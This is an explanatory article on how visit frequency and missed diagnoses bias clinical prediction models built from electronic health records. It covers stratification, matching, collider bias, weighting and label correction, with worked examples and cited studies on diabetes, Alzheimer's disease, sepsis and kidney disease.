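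Detection bias can persist within wide strata. Suppose that a stratum labelled "two or more visits" contains equal numbers of people who visit twice and people who visit 12 times. Both groups have a true prevalence of 10%, and each visit has a 20% chance of detecting the disease in someone who has it. Doctors would record the disease in 36% of the ill people who visit twice and 93% of those who visit 12 times. A model that uses only the visit count would then have an AUROC of 0.62 within this stratum. Researchers can check for this bias by calculating the AUROC of a contact-only model within each stratum. If it is clearly above 0.5, people in that stratum still differ in contact in ways that predict the outcome, and narrower strata may be worth trying.

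When Yoon and colleagues retrained models separately on each stratum, two neural networks that read visits in order did worse in both strata than in the whole group. One of them, RETAIN, had an AUROC of 0.856 for all patients, 0.847 for those with 1–7 visits and 0.802 for those with more. The pooled score may partly reflect differences between strata, or the networks may have done worse because they had fewer patients to train on. The second possibility is a reason to score the existing model in each stratum before training new ones.

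*Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a study that predicted type 2 diabetes in patients with mental illness, stratified performance by two other measures of how much the record contained, the number of earlier HbA1c tests and the number of months since the first contact. The model's AUROC was stable across both. A version that used only whether doctors had made each measurement, and not the result, had an AUROC of 0.60. The researchers also checked whether non-cases had missed the defining blood tests during follow-up, and found that this didn't drive their results. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the model mainly detected who got tested.

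### Strata with few cases

Narrower strata contain fewer cases, and the shortage is worst among rare visitors, who have fewer recorded diagnoses. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.68 has a margin of error of about ±0.06 with 100 cases and ±0.12 with 25, no matter how many non-cases there are. For a sensitivity of 60%, the margin grows from about ±10 percentage points with 100 cases to ±19 with 25. A stratum with 25 cases can therefore reveal a very large drop in performance but not a moderate difference.

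Researchers usually calculate the margins of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of patients from the test set, with replacement, and scoring the model on each. *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2009) recommends this method for adjusted AUROCs. In the diabetes study of patients with mental illness, some strata were so small that certain samples contained only cases or only non-cases, and the researchers could not draw error bars for those strata. It is better to merge such strata, or to report the number of cases and leave out the AUROC.

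Jeanselme and colleagues divided patients into thirds by contact days and reported the largest difference in performance between one group and the rest. Averaged over groupings by sex, race and healthcare use, this gap at Columbia was 0.05 to 0.09 for the six pretrained models and 0.14 for the best of several simpler models built from event counts and similar summaries. The largest gap is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show which group a model performs poorly for, or whether that group is the rare visitors. When a patient has several predictions, researchers should sample whole patients. Jeanselme and colleagues sampled single predictions, and acknowledge that this may understate the uncertainty for new patients.

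### When rare visitors do worse

If a model has a lower AUROC among people with little contact with healthcare, the most likely reason is that it has less information about them. Errors in the recorded outcome can also raise or lower the AUROC. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) could measure both problems because they linked the records of two Massachusetts care networks to Medicare claims, which include care from other providers.

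The patients were 65 or older and had a cardiovascular condition, diabetes or a related prescription. An existing algorithm estimated how much of each patient's care the network's record contained, mainly from signs of regular primary care such as check-ups, screening tests and repeated visits to the same doctor. Kar and colleagues built and compared separate models for the fifth of patients with the most complete records and for everyone else. The table shows results from the test network, which had 103,061 patients. The outcome is a heart attack or stroke within a year.

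| | Most complete fifth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome, network record only | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Had the outcome, record plus claims | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| AUROC against network record | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| AUROC against record plus claims | 0.802 | 0.659 |

Patients with the most complete files had more heart attacks and strokes than the others in the network's own record, but fewer when claims were included. The record contained 60% of the events among patients with the most complete files and only 28% among the others. The rates that include claims look too high for new events in a single year, so some of the codes probably refer to earlier heart attacks and strokes, but this would not explain why the network missed so many of them.

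AUROCs calculated against the network record overstated the performance of both models, especially the model for patients with less complete files. Without the claims, the difference in AUROC between the groups would have appeared to be 0.085 instead of 0.143. For deaths, which the record captured much better in both groups, the choice of outcome data changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

Kar and colleagues attribute the second group's lower scores mainly to missing information. The second group was also less healthy, with 9.1% of patients dying within the year compared with 4.5% in the first. This may explain some of the difference in AUROC.

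In a hospital's data, the stratum with the fewest visits can contain healthy people who need no doctor, ill people who can't afford one, and ill people who often see doctors elsewhere and have their records in another system. A single AUROC for that stratum combines all three groups.

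## What happens when patients are matched on visit counts or visits are adjusted for?

In matching, researchers account for visit frequency when they select patients, rather than stratifying them afterwards. They match each case to one or more non-cases with a similar visit history, and usually the same sex and a similar age. Visit frequency then does little to help a model tell the two groups apart.

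To match on many characteristics at once, researchers often use a propensity score. They fit a regression that uses age, sex, number of visits and other characteristics to estimate how likely each person is to be a case, then pair each case with the non-cases whose estimates are closest. People with different characteristics can have the same score, so an older man with few visits might be paired with a younger man with many. The matching is therefore meant to make the groups similar on average, not person by person, and researchers have to compare the averages to see whether it worked.

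### Matching the training set or the test set

Matching the training set changes what the model learns, and matching the test set changes which patients it has to tell apart. In the 10,000-person example, a model that used both a blood test and the visit group had an AUROC of 0.76 against recorded diagnoses. If researchers pair each of the 469 recorded cases with a non-case from the same visit group, half of the matched people in each group are cases. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns nothing from visit frequency and relies on the blood test alone.

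| Model trained on | AUROC on everyone | AUROC on matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Matched patients | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The AUROC of the model trained on everyone drops to 0.69 on matched patients, where visit frequency doesn't help prediction. The model trained on matched patients also scores 0.69 on everyone because it didn't learn to use visit frequency. Both models have an AUROC of 0.70 for the true disease, so the 0.07 lost through matching came from detection.

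As with stratification, matching could cause a similar fall without any detection bias if frequent visitors were sicker, because the model would lose a real sign of illness.

A model trained on matched patients can also still give frequent visitors higher risk scores if its inputs build up with visits. Suppose the input is not the blood test but a risk factor that 60% of ill people and 20% of well people have, and doctors have a 20% chance of recording it at each visit. The model correctly learns that a code for this factor indicates higher risk. But the code appears in the records of 44% of ill people who made six visits and only 12% of those who made one. When tested on everyone, the model has an AUROC of 0.64 against recorded diagnoses and 0.59 against the true disease.

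Matching also disturbs calibration. A model trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases gives an average risk of about 50%, although only 4.7% of the population has a recorded diagnosis. Researchers who know what share of the non-cases they sampled can scale the risks back down. A single scaling factor would still give rare and frequent visitors about the same average risk, because matching removes the difference in their recorded rates from the training data.

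### Predicting Alzheimer's disease with and without matching

Tang, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging electronic health records and knowledge networks for Alzheimer's disease prediction*, trained models both ways on records from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The cases were 749 people whom specialists at the university's memory clinic had diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The controls were 250,545 people with no dementia diagnosis. Everyone was at least 55 at the index date and had records starting at least seven years before it. The index date was the first dementia diagnosis or first prescription of a dementia drug for cases, and a year before the last recorded visit for controls.

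Tang and colleagues held out 30% of the patients for testing, including about 225 with Alzheimer's disease. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on data ending seven years, five years, three years, one year or one day before the index date. The first version used clinical inputs, which were diagnoses, drugs and abnormal test results. The second added personal details and measures of contact with healthcare, such as the number of earlier visits and the length of the record. They then retrained both versions after matching each case in the training set with eight controls. They left the test set unmatched, so every score in the table is for the same ordinary mix of patients.

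| Training patients | Inputs | AUROC seven years before | AUROC one day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Clinical | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Everyone | Clinical, personal details and contact | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Matched | Clinical | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Matched | Clinical, personal details and contact | 0.61 | 0.71 |

When the clinical model predicted Alzheimer's disease seven years ahead, matching cut its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.58, removing nearly two-thirds of its margin above chance. For predictions one day ahead, matching lowered the AUROC by only 0.04. By then, many records included memory complaints, which predict the disease regardless of a person's age or how often they see a doctor. These complaints may also indicate that a doctor already suspected the disease, since the prediction came only a day ahead.

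Visits can't take the blame for the whole fall, because Tang and colleagues matched on a good deal more. Their list included birth year, age, sex, race and ethnicity, age at first visit, years in the record, number of visits and number of different entries. Age alone could account for much of it. The cases were born in 1934 on average and the controls in 1945 or 1946. If birth years follow bell curves whose spreads differ between the groups, the AUROC of a model that knows only the birth year is:

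AUROC = Φ(difference in averages ÷ √(spread among cases² + spread among controls²))

A difference of 11.6 years, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 10.2, gives 0.84. The model with all the inputs reached 0.86 seven years ahead. Tang and colleagues don't report a version matched on age, sex and ethnicity but not on visits, which would have separated the two influences.

Matching also shrank the training set. The one-year version had 523 cases and 4,184 controls, down from about 175,000 controls before matching, and having so few healthy people in the training data may have made the model worse. Matching balanced visits well, since a typical case had about 40 earlier visits and a typical control about 37. It balanced ethnicity less well, since 21.4% of cases and 16.8% of controls were Asian or Pacific Islander.

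The small number of cases matters most for the weaker scores. With about 225 cases, an AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.04. Tang and colleagues averaged each score over 300 random samples of 1,000 test patients, and each sample contained only about three people with Alzheimer's disease. When they trained separate matched models for men, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 across the time points. An AUROC of 0.41 is worse than guessing, and with only about 84 male cases in the test set, chance is the most likely explanation for at least part of that result.

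Matching changed which inputs the models relied on. High cholesterol and memory loss became more important, and high blood pressure became less so. Tang and colleagues suggest that high blood pressure may have stood in for age or general ill health. They matched patients mainly to identify conditions worth investigating as early signs or causes, and they offered the unmatched models for prediction.

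### What later Alzheimer's models did

In *Predicting Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis, a Decade or more Years before Onset*, Taneja, Boyce and colleagues (2025) studied 19,473 people with Alzheimer's disease or another dementia and 111,922 controls from a large health system in Pittsburgh. They matched the two groups only on the index date, not on use of care. Age and the number of visits were among the model's inputs. With data ending ten years before diagnosis, the model had an AUROC of 0.80. Its important inputs included mammograms, colonoscopies and flu vaccines, which are part of routine preventive care. Taneja and colleagues note that people who go for screening tend to be wealthier, better educated and insured.

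*Early prediction of Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal electronic health records* (Li, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) matched patients on use of care. It compared 61,537 US veterans with Alzheimer's disease to 234,105 without, nearly all of them men. Each case had up to four controls, also matched on age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and Charlson index, a score that adds up serious illnesses. The model's inputs were 122 words and phrases that doctors use in their notes about memory, speech, mood and similar matters. Its AUROC was 0.577 ten years before diagnosis and 0.861 one day before.

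Li and colleagues matched the patients before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test set was matched too. The score of 0.577 therefore measures how well the model ranks veterans who are already alike in age, illness and use of care, which is much harder than ranking the whole population. The gap between 0.577 and 0.80 doesn't show that visits inflated the Pittsburgh score, because the two models also used different inputs and different patients, and only the Pittsburgh model could use age. Matching on the Charlson index may also have removed real risk factors, since the index counts diabetes and stroke.

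Even after being matched with controls on use of care, the veterans with Alzheimer's disease averaged 62.4 notes containing at least one of the keywords, compared with 43.2 for controls. They also had more keywords per such note (4.9 against 4.1), but most of the difference in total keywords came from the number of notes. Some of the extra notes must reflect symptoms, because a note counts only if a doctor wrote down something relevant, but others may reflect visits that the matching failed to balance. Li and colleagues expected this problem and also tracked keywords per note over time.

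### When visits are a confounder

Whether matching or adjusting helps depends on what causes what. Epidemiologists work this out by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to draw this diagram before choosing their data.

In the first diagram, one arrow runs from "visits" to "diabetes in the record" and another to "depression in the record", with no arrow between the two diseases. People who visit often are more likely to have each disease recorded, so the two are correlated in the record even if the diseases are unrelated. Visits are then a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading link between its effects.

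Researchers usually measure the link between two conditions with an odds ratio. The odds of a disease are the number of people with it divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A value of 1 means no link. In the 10,000-person example, hay fever is unrelated to the disease, but the odds of a recorded diagnosis are 1.4 times as high among people with a hay fever code. Among people who visit equally often, the odds ratio is 1. Adjusting for visits by adding the visit count to the regression compares people with similar counts, which gives the right answer here.

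In 2016, Goldstein and colleagues tested adjusting for the number of visits, using simulations and records from Duke University's health system. In the simulations, the link between two conditions came out too strong when doctors often missed them, and the error grew if one of the conditions also led to more visits. Adjusting removed the error and mattered most for the conditions that doctors missed most often. Catalog of Bias reports that in the Duke records, adjustment lowered the odds ratio between diabetes and depression from 2.15 to 1.36.

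According to Healthcare Economist, Goldstein and colleagues compared four versions of the regression, with demographics, the number of visits, the Charlson index, or both visits and the index. They argued that a visit count accounts for unequal chances of diagnosis but can also stand in for general ill health, which might cause both diabetes and depression. An adjusted odds ratio can't show which of the two the visit count adjusted for.

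An earlier study of the same two diseases, *Does Diabetes Double the Risk of Depression?* (O'Connor, Crain and colleagues, 2009), compared 14,144 adults who had diabetes with two sets of controls, one matched on age and sex and the other also on the number of primary care visits. Among people with few visits, the odds ratio for a new depression diagnosis in those with diabetes was 1.46 compared with the first set of controls and 1.32 compared with the second. Among people with more than four visits, the comparison with the second set showed no link (odds ratio 0.99). O'Connor and colleagues concluded that diabetes raises the risk of a new depression diagnosis little or not at all.

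These studies show that adjustment lowers the estimate, but they have no outside measurement to check whether the lower estimate is more accurate. Conderino and colleagues compared the records of young New Yorkers with health surveys, which ask people about their illnesses whether or not they see a doctor. Asthma and diabetes occurred together much more often in the records than in the surveys. Of the corrections they tried, those that treated visits as a cause of recorded diagnoses brought the estimate closest to the surveys. The records and surveys already largely agreed on the links between diabetes and race or ethnicity, so the same adjustment had less to correct.

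Adjustment still leaves errors in the diagnoses. McGee and colleagues argue that adjusting for the number of visits may not fully correct the bias, because the underlying problem is misclassification. In the six-visit group with false codes, for example, 263 of the 632 people with a recorded diagnosis don't have the disease. If a risk factor is present in 40% of ill people and 20% of well people, its true odds ratio is 2.7. Calculated from the recorded diagnoses, the odds ratio in this group is only 1.8, although everyone in it made exactly six visits.

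### When visits are a collider

In the second diagram the arrows are reversed and run from "gout" and "rheumatoid arthritis" to "visits", because each disease leads people to see a doctor. Visits are now a collider, a variable that two others cause. Even if the two diseases are unrelated in the population, they can be associated among people selected for how often, or where, they see a doctor.

Weiskopf and colleagues illustrate this with an invented class of medical students. Half the students look up gout and rheumatoid arthritis in the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and find a risk ratio of 1.0, meaning that rheumatoid arthritis is equally common in patients with and without gout. To save time, the other half use only the 1,427 patients who had attended the rheumatology clinic. They find a risk ratio of 0.11 and conclude that gout might protect people from rheumatoid arthritis.

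An example illustrates how such a result arises. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 people have gout and 10% have rheumatoid arthritis, independently of each other, and that a clinic sees 90% of the people with either disease and 1% of everyone else.

| | In the clinic | With rheumatoid arthritis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gout | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| No gout | 891 | 810 | 91% |

The risk ratio is again 0.11, but gout did not protect anyone from rheumatoid arthritis. Clinic patients without gout must have come for some other reason, which was nearly always rheumatoid arthritis.

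Selecting patients can condition on a collider even when the selection rule doesn't use visits. Weiskopf and colleagues give the example of a study that includes only patients whose gout was confirmed by drawing fluid from the joint. Rheumatologists perform this test more often than family doctors, so the rule mostly selects the rheumatology clinic's patients and brings back the false protective effect. Requiring a diagnosis code can do the same, because specialists are more likely to record gout properly.

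If researchers have chosen their patients in this way, Weiskopf and colleagues consider the error fatal, because no later adjustment can bring back the people left out. The error can't be avoided entirely, since everyone with a record has used care. Researchers can reduce it by choosing a kind of visit that the diseases affect less. Gout and rheumatoid arthritis change a person's chance of seeing a rheumatologist far more than their chance of seeing a family doctor, so a sample from primary care would be less distorted. Countries with universal care would also provide better samples.

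What doctors find also depends on the type of visit. *Disease associations depend on visit type*, a 2019 study of records from 1,048 departments and clinics at the University of Pennsylvania, compared visits for cancer with visits to obstetricians and gynaecologists. Cancer diagnoses were more common at the cancer visits and infectious diseases at the others. The study therefore recommends that researchers report the types of visit in their data. A plain visit count treats ten chemotherapy appointments and ten check-ups as equal opportunities to notice diabetes.

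The diabetes and depression results look less secure given the second diagram, because both diseases lead to visits. People without diabetes who see a family doctor more than ten times have another reason for going, and depression is a common one. O'Connor and colleagues could therefore have found no link between diabetes and depression among frequent visitors partly because the controls were unusually ill.

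A weaker version of the problem arises when neither disease causes visits directly. Suppose a bad knee leads to visits and, by stopping people exercising, to diabetes, while loneliness leads to both visits and depression. Adjusting for visits would create a link between bad knees and loneliness, and through them between diabetes and depression. Epidemiologists call this M bias, after the shape of its causal diagram. Goldstein and colleagues judged that it is usually much smaller than the confounding that adjustment removes.

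### The same adjustment at two hospitals

In real records, visits are often both a cause and an effect, so the same adjustment can have very different results in different places. Roger, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss*, compared 8,496 patients who had lost two or more pregnancies with 53,278 who had given birth, at UCSF and at Stanford. They tested about 1,600 diagnoses one at a time, first adjusting for age, race and ethnicity, and then also for the number of visits.

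| | UCSF | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Median visits, patients with pregnancy losses | 42.5 | 31 |
| Median visits, controls | 41 | 14 |
| Diagnoses significantly more common with losses, before adjusting for visits | 51 | 330 |
| The same, after adjusting for visits | 42 | 56 |
| Median fall in odds ratios after adjusting | 13% | 49% |

At UCSF, patients with pregnancy losses and controls had made almost the same number of visits, so there was little difference to adjust for. At Stanford, the patients with pregnancy losses had made more than twice as many visits as the controls, and most of their extra diagnoses disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this difference.

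The adjustment also made the two hospitals' results more similar. Before adjustment, 12 diagnoses had significant links to pregnancy losses in opposite directions at the two hospitals. Depression, for example, had an odds ratio of 0.70 at UCSF and 1.78 at Stanford. After adjustment, only one diagnosis still had links in opposite directions. Of the 42 diagnoses that were more common with pregnancy losses at both hospitals, 33 remained so, and these shared links are harder to explain by the habits of either hospital.

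Roger and colleagues nevertheless kept the unadjusted results as their main analysis. People see doctors for infertility and menstrual problems, so adjusting for visits could hide real links between these conditions and pregnancy loss. This is more likely because they counted visits until a year after the second loss or the birth, so some visits must have resulted from the loss itself.

They also warn against reading the 13% and 49% as the amount of bias. Odds ratios are noncollapsible, which means they can change when researchers adjust for something that isn't a confounder. Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of people without a diagnosis and 25% of people with it in one group, and in 50% and 75% in another. The odds ratio is 3 in both groups. If the groups are the same size and the diagnosis is equally common in each, the combined figures are 30% and 50%, which gives an odds ratio of about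 2.3. Adjusting for group raises it back to 3, although group isn't a confounder.

### Weighting by how often people visit

When patients have repeated measurements, researchers can use inverse intensity weighting, which keeps every measurement but changes how much each one counts. The visit intensity is the rate at which a patient is making visits at a given moment. Each measurement's weight is one divided by that rate relative to other patients' rates.

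Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an average HbA1c of 5.5% and get tested twice a year, while the other half average 7.5% and get tested eight times a year. The average of all the results on file is 7.1%, because the patients with high blood sugar supply four-fifths of them, but the average across patients is 6.5%. Giving each result from the frequently tested half a weight of one quarter brings the average of the results to 6.5%.

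Researchers don't know the visit rates in advance, so they estimate them from the data. *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024) gives the relative rate as

relative visit rate = exp(γ₁w₁ + γ₂w₂ + …)

where the w's are a patient's characteristics at that moment and each γ measures how strongly one of them affects visiting. The w's can include earlier test results and facts that play no part in the main analysis, such as distance from the clinic. This is an advantage over ordinary adjustment, because the visit history affects only the weights and doesn't enter the regression as a variable that might be a collider.

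Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, applied the method to 271 children who had received organ transplants to study whether steroids, which suppress the immune system, make cytomegalovirus more likely to appear in the blood. Doctors tested some children for the virus much more often than others. Both steroids and the infection can lead to more testing, so analyzing only the times when children were tested means selecting on a collider.

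Without weights, the rate of infection was 1.83 times as high with steroids as without (margin of error 1.02 to 3.28). With weights, the ratio was 1.37 (0.73 to 2.57). In an earlier talk, Vader had reported a fall from 1.91 to 1.49. A related method, which repeatedly draws random subsets of the measurements instead of weighting them, gave 1.40. The ratio fell with weighting, as Vader and colleagues expected, but the study was small, and the weighted estimate is compatible with a strong harmful effect, a mild protective one, or none.

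The weights are correct only if the patient's recorded history explains everything that links visiting to the outcome. *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* (2023) stresses that nobody can verify this from the data. For example, the assumption fails when a child comes in because of a fever that started that morning, since nothing in the record predicted the visit. The paper therefore proposes repeating the analysis with several assumed strengths for the unexplained link to see how much the result changes.

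Weighting visits also corrects only the visit stage, not the test stage that Yang and colleagues describe. It cannot account for patients who never visit, because they have no measurements to weight.

### From associations to predictions

Adjusting for a collider is an error in a study of whether gout affects the risk of rheumatoid arthritis because it can bias the odds ratio. Including visits in a prediction model is not an error in the same way, because the developer needs accurate risks for the patients who will receive them and doesn't need each input to be a cause.

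The collider problem still affects prediction models through the choice of patients. A model trained in the rheumatology clinic would learn that people without gout are likely to have rheumatoid arthritis. With the round numbers above, this rule alone has an AUROC of 0.90 in the clinic but 0.50 in the general population. The same can happen on a smaller scale when researchers train on patients with many visits or match controls to cases on visit count. The matched controls have other illnesses that explain their visits, and the model may learn to treat those illnesses as signs of lower risk.

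The timing of the visit count matters for predictions as much as for associations. Researchers who match patients on visits from the months just before a diagnosis are partly matching on the early symptoms that the model should detect. Visits from several years earlier better reflect how often a person usually seeks care, though in a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, some of those visits may still result from early effects of the disease.

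Because visits reflect both illness and detection, researchers should report the score both with and without matching or adjustment, as neither is automatically the right one. The table shows scores for the model that uses the blood test and the visit group in three versions of the 10,000-person population, all with a 20% chance of detection at each visit. The matched column gives the contact-adjusted AUROC.

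| Share who are ill | AUROC against the record | AUROC against the record, matched on visits | AUROC against true disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of both groups | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 15% of frequent visitors, 5% of rare visitors | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 5% of frequent visitors, 15% of rare visitors | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

If frequent and infrequent visitors are equally ill, the matched score is almost right. If frequent visitors are sicker, the truth lies between the matched and unmatched scores, because matching discards some real information contained in the visits. A large gap between the scores means that the model's performance depends heavily on how often people visit, and which score is closer to the truth depends on why they visit.

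The last row shows the case where poor access keeps ill people away from doctors. The two scores are nearly identical, which would reassure most readers, but both are too high. Doctors have recorded the disease in only 150 of the 750 ill people who rarely visit, so the other 600 count as healthy in both comparisons.

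## How can a model be tested when people who seldom visit go undiagnosed?

Stratification, matching and prediction gaps all compare a model's predictions with recorded diagnoses, so an undiagnosed ill person counts as healthy. If the model flags that person, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

### A perfect model with a poor score

In the original 10,000-person example, the disease affects 10% of both groups and each visit has a 20% chance of revealing it. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 people who are ill and nobody else. Among rare visitors, it would flag 500 people, but doctors would record the disease in only 100 of them, so it would appear to be right 20% of the time. Among frequent visitors, it would also flag 500, and doctors would record the disease in 369, so it would appear to be right 74% of the time. The detector is equally accurate in both groups, and the difference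 arises only because doctors record more of the disease in frequent visitors.

The same distortion affects ordinary models. Suppose a model flags 300 ill and 300 healthy people among rare visitors, and the same numbers among frequent visitors. Half of its alarms are correct in each group, but when they are checked against recorded diagnoses, 10% appear correct for rare visitors and 37% for frequent visitors.

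Missed diagnoses lower the AUROC less. The perfect detector still scores 0.97 against the record, because the 9,000 healthy people rank below all the recorded cases. If the developer changes it to rank ill frequent visitors above ill rare visitors, the score rises to 0.99. The detector is no better at finding the disease, and if a clinic can only follow up 500 people, all of them will now be frequent visitors.

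Sensitivity measured against recorded diagnoses can look perfect too, since the detector catches all 469 recorded cases. In real data, the recorded cases are often the more obvious ones. Jeong and colleagues found that among people with undiagnosed low haemoglobin, doctors diagnosed anaemia within five years in 23% of those just below the threshold and 54% of those furthest below it. A model that catches most recorded cases may therefore miss many milder cases.

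### Undiagnosed, or diagnosed somewhere else

A diagnosis can be missing from a patient's record because no doctor has made it, or because a doctor made it in another health system. The second problem is common in the United States, where people often use several unconnected hospitals and clinics.

Sunog, Magdamo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record*, studied 54,638 patients in a Massachusetts hospital network who had started a diabetes drug. They found signs of a primary care doctor inside the network, such as an annual wellness visit, for 17,112 of these patients. They then compared rates of new dementia diagnoses at each age with those in a published study of Medicare claims from more than eight million people. Up to the age of 75, patients with and without signs of such a doctor both had rates close to the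 published ones. Above 75, the rate still matched for patients with these signs but was roughly 40% lower for patients without them.

These patients are unlikely to have had less dementia, because they were sicker in general. According to the state's death register, they died at about twice the rate of Massachusetts residents of the same age and sex. Most of them probably came to the network for specialist treatment and had a family doctor elsewhere. Before their first diabetes prescription, 57.5% had no HbA1c result on file, compared with 8.1% of patients with a primary care doctor in the network.

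Sunog and colleagues studied patients with diabetes in one network, so their dementia rates may differ from those of Medicare patients in general. The Medicare study also counted only diagnosed dementia. Agreement between the two studies' rates suggests that the network's records contain most of the diagnoses doctors made, but it doesn't show that doctors diagnosed everyone with dementia.

Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, defines observability as the probability that an outcome appears in the record if it really happened. For an outcome with no false entries:

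Observability = recorded rate ÷ true rate

Yan compared the recorded and true rates of readmission within 30 days among people with kidney failure. The recorded rate came from 5,564 hospital stays at Duke. Yan estimated the true rate from Medicare claims for 53,009 stays across North Carolina. The claims include readmissions to any hospital, and Yan weighted them so that the patients resembled Duke's. This method doesn't require matching individual patients between the two sources.

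| Group | Recorded readmission rate | Estimated true rate | Estimated observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98.0% |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 83.9% |
| Non-Hispanic White patients | 23.6% | 29.5% | 79.9% |
| Hispanic patients | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57.2% |

The claims suggest that women return to hospital more often than men but go to other hospitals, even though men and women have similar recorded rates. The figure for Hispanic patients is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 31% to 84%, because they had only 93 stays and about 14 recorded readmissions.

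The estimates also depend on the weighting. Before weighting, ordinary high blood pressure appeared in 39.2% of Duke's records but 0.8% of the claims, which looks more like a difference in coding than in health. The Duke data also ran until 2022 and the claims until 2018, so changes in care could have affected the comparison.

Yan used simulations to test whether researchers could detect from the recorded data that outcomes were recorded more often for some people than for others. A patient characteristic changed the true risk in one version and only the chance that the outcome was recorded in the other. In both versions, adding the characteristic to the model improved calibration within the groups and left the difference in AUROC between them unchanged. A researcher with only the recorded data could not have told the versions apart, but in the second, adding the characteristic made the model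 underestimate the risk of people whose outcomes often went unrecorded.

### How missed cases affect training

Many researchers define an outcome by a test result and count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* describes how this can make undertesting worse. If doctors test people in one group less often than equally ill people in another, the model predicts a lower risk for the first group. Doctors who follow the model then test that group even less.

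Missed cases don't always make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. In simulations, the difference in AUROC between groups stayed at or below 0.01 when doctors undertested the group with the lower true risk, even when they missed most of its cases. The difference grew when they undertested the group with the higher risk, because that group contained most of the ill people. For visit frequency, this suggests that missed cases harm ranking most when poor access keeps the sickest people away. The simulations made the problem easier than it usually is, since the inputs separated ill from healthy people perfectly and doctors mostly tested those at highest risk. The predicted risks can also be wrong even when the difference in AUROC is small.

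In records of about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital, the same researchers found that Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove that doctors treated equally ill patients differently, because the groups may have come to hospital for different reasons.

### Correcting the labels

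Training only on tested patients avoids false negatives, but tested patients differ from untested ones. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method that uses both groups. It has four steps:

1. Train a model of the disease on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of having the test.
3. Use the disease model's predicted risk as a provisional label for each untested patient.
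4. Retrain the disease model on the real and provisional labels, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

During retraining, a penalty lowers the predicted risks of untested patients, especially those who had a high chance of being tested. For example, if an untested patient's provisional risk is 30%, the penalty alone would lower it to about 24% if the chance of a test was 80%, and to about 29% if the chance was 10%. This counteracts models' tendency to give higher risks to people whom doctors test more often.

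In simulated data, a model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUROC of 0.657 for predicting the true disease, while the new method reached 0.787. A model trained only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815, but its results varied much more between simulations. Chang and Wiens also used the records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, a test used to define sepsis. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and hid some of them using invented rules for who got tested. The new method had a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses.

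The method gives no information about people who have no chance of being tested, including anyone who never sees a doctor. It also assumes that group membership affects testing but not the disease.

Another method infers missed cases from how advanced the disease is when doctors find it. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model to estimate, from occasional test results, how a patient moves through three unseen stages: no disease, early disease and late disease.

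Suppose an untested patient with early disease has a 10% chance of progressing to late disease in each period. If doctors test 10% of early cases per period in one group and 5% in another, they will eventually find about 53% of cases early in the first group and 34% in the second. Researchers can use these shares to estimate how often doctors miss the disease in each group.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the method to chronic kidney disease in UK records. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for kidney damage in any six months, because doctors monitor them for it. The researchers estimated how many people without diabetes would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often. An ordinary model predicted too few cases, with 1.55 cases for each one predicted. For a model trained on the corrected outcomes, the ratio was 1.01.

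Nobody can observe what would have happened with equal testing, so the method estimates some of the cases in these ratios. The estimates rely on the assumptions that the disease never improves, tests are always right, the disease progresses equally fast in both groups, and doctors are equally likely to test late cases in both. When the researchers broke some of these assumptions in simulations, the corrected model was still better calibrated than the uncorrected one. But simulations can't show whether the assumptions hold for real kidney disease.

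### Outcomes that don't depend on visits

The most direct solution is to find out who is ill without relying on doctors' decisions. UK Biobank tested participants' blood at enrolment, so Jeong and colleagues could train models to predict the blood results as well as recorded diagnoses. All the models used the same inputs, which excluded the enrolment blood results.

In one study, researchers tested models on people with no diagnosis on record and counted how many of the tenth with the highest predicted risk had blood results in the disease range. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people in the diabetes range than models trained on blood results, 23% fewer for kidney disease and 29% fewer for anaemia. Finding one person with low haemoglobin would take 15 blood tests using the model trained on diagnoses, 11 using the model trained on blood results, and 33 if people were chosen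 at random.

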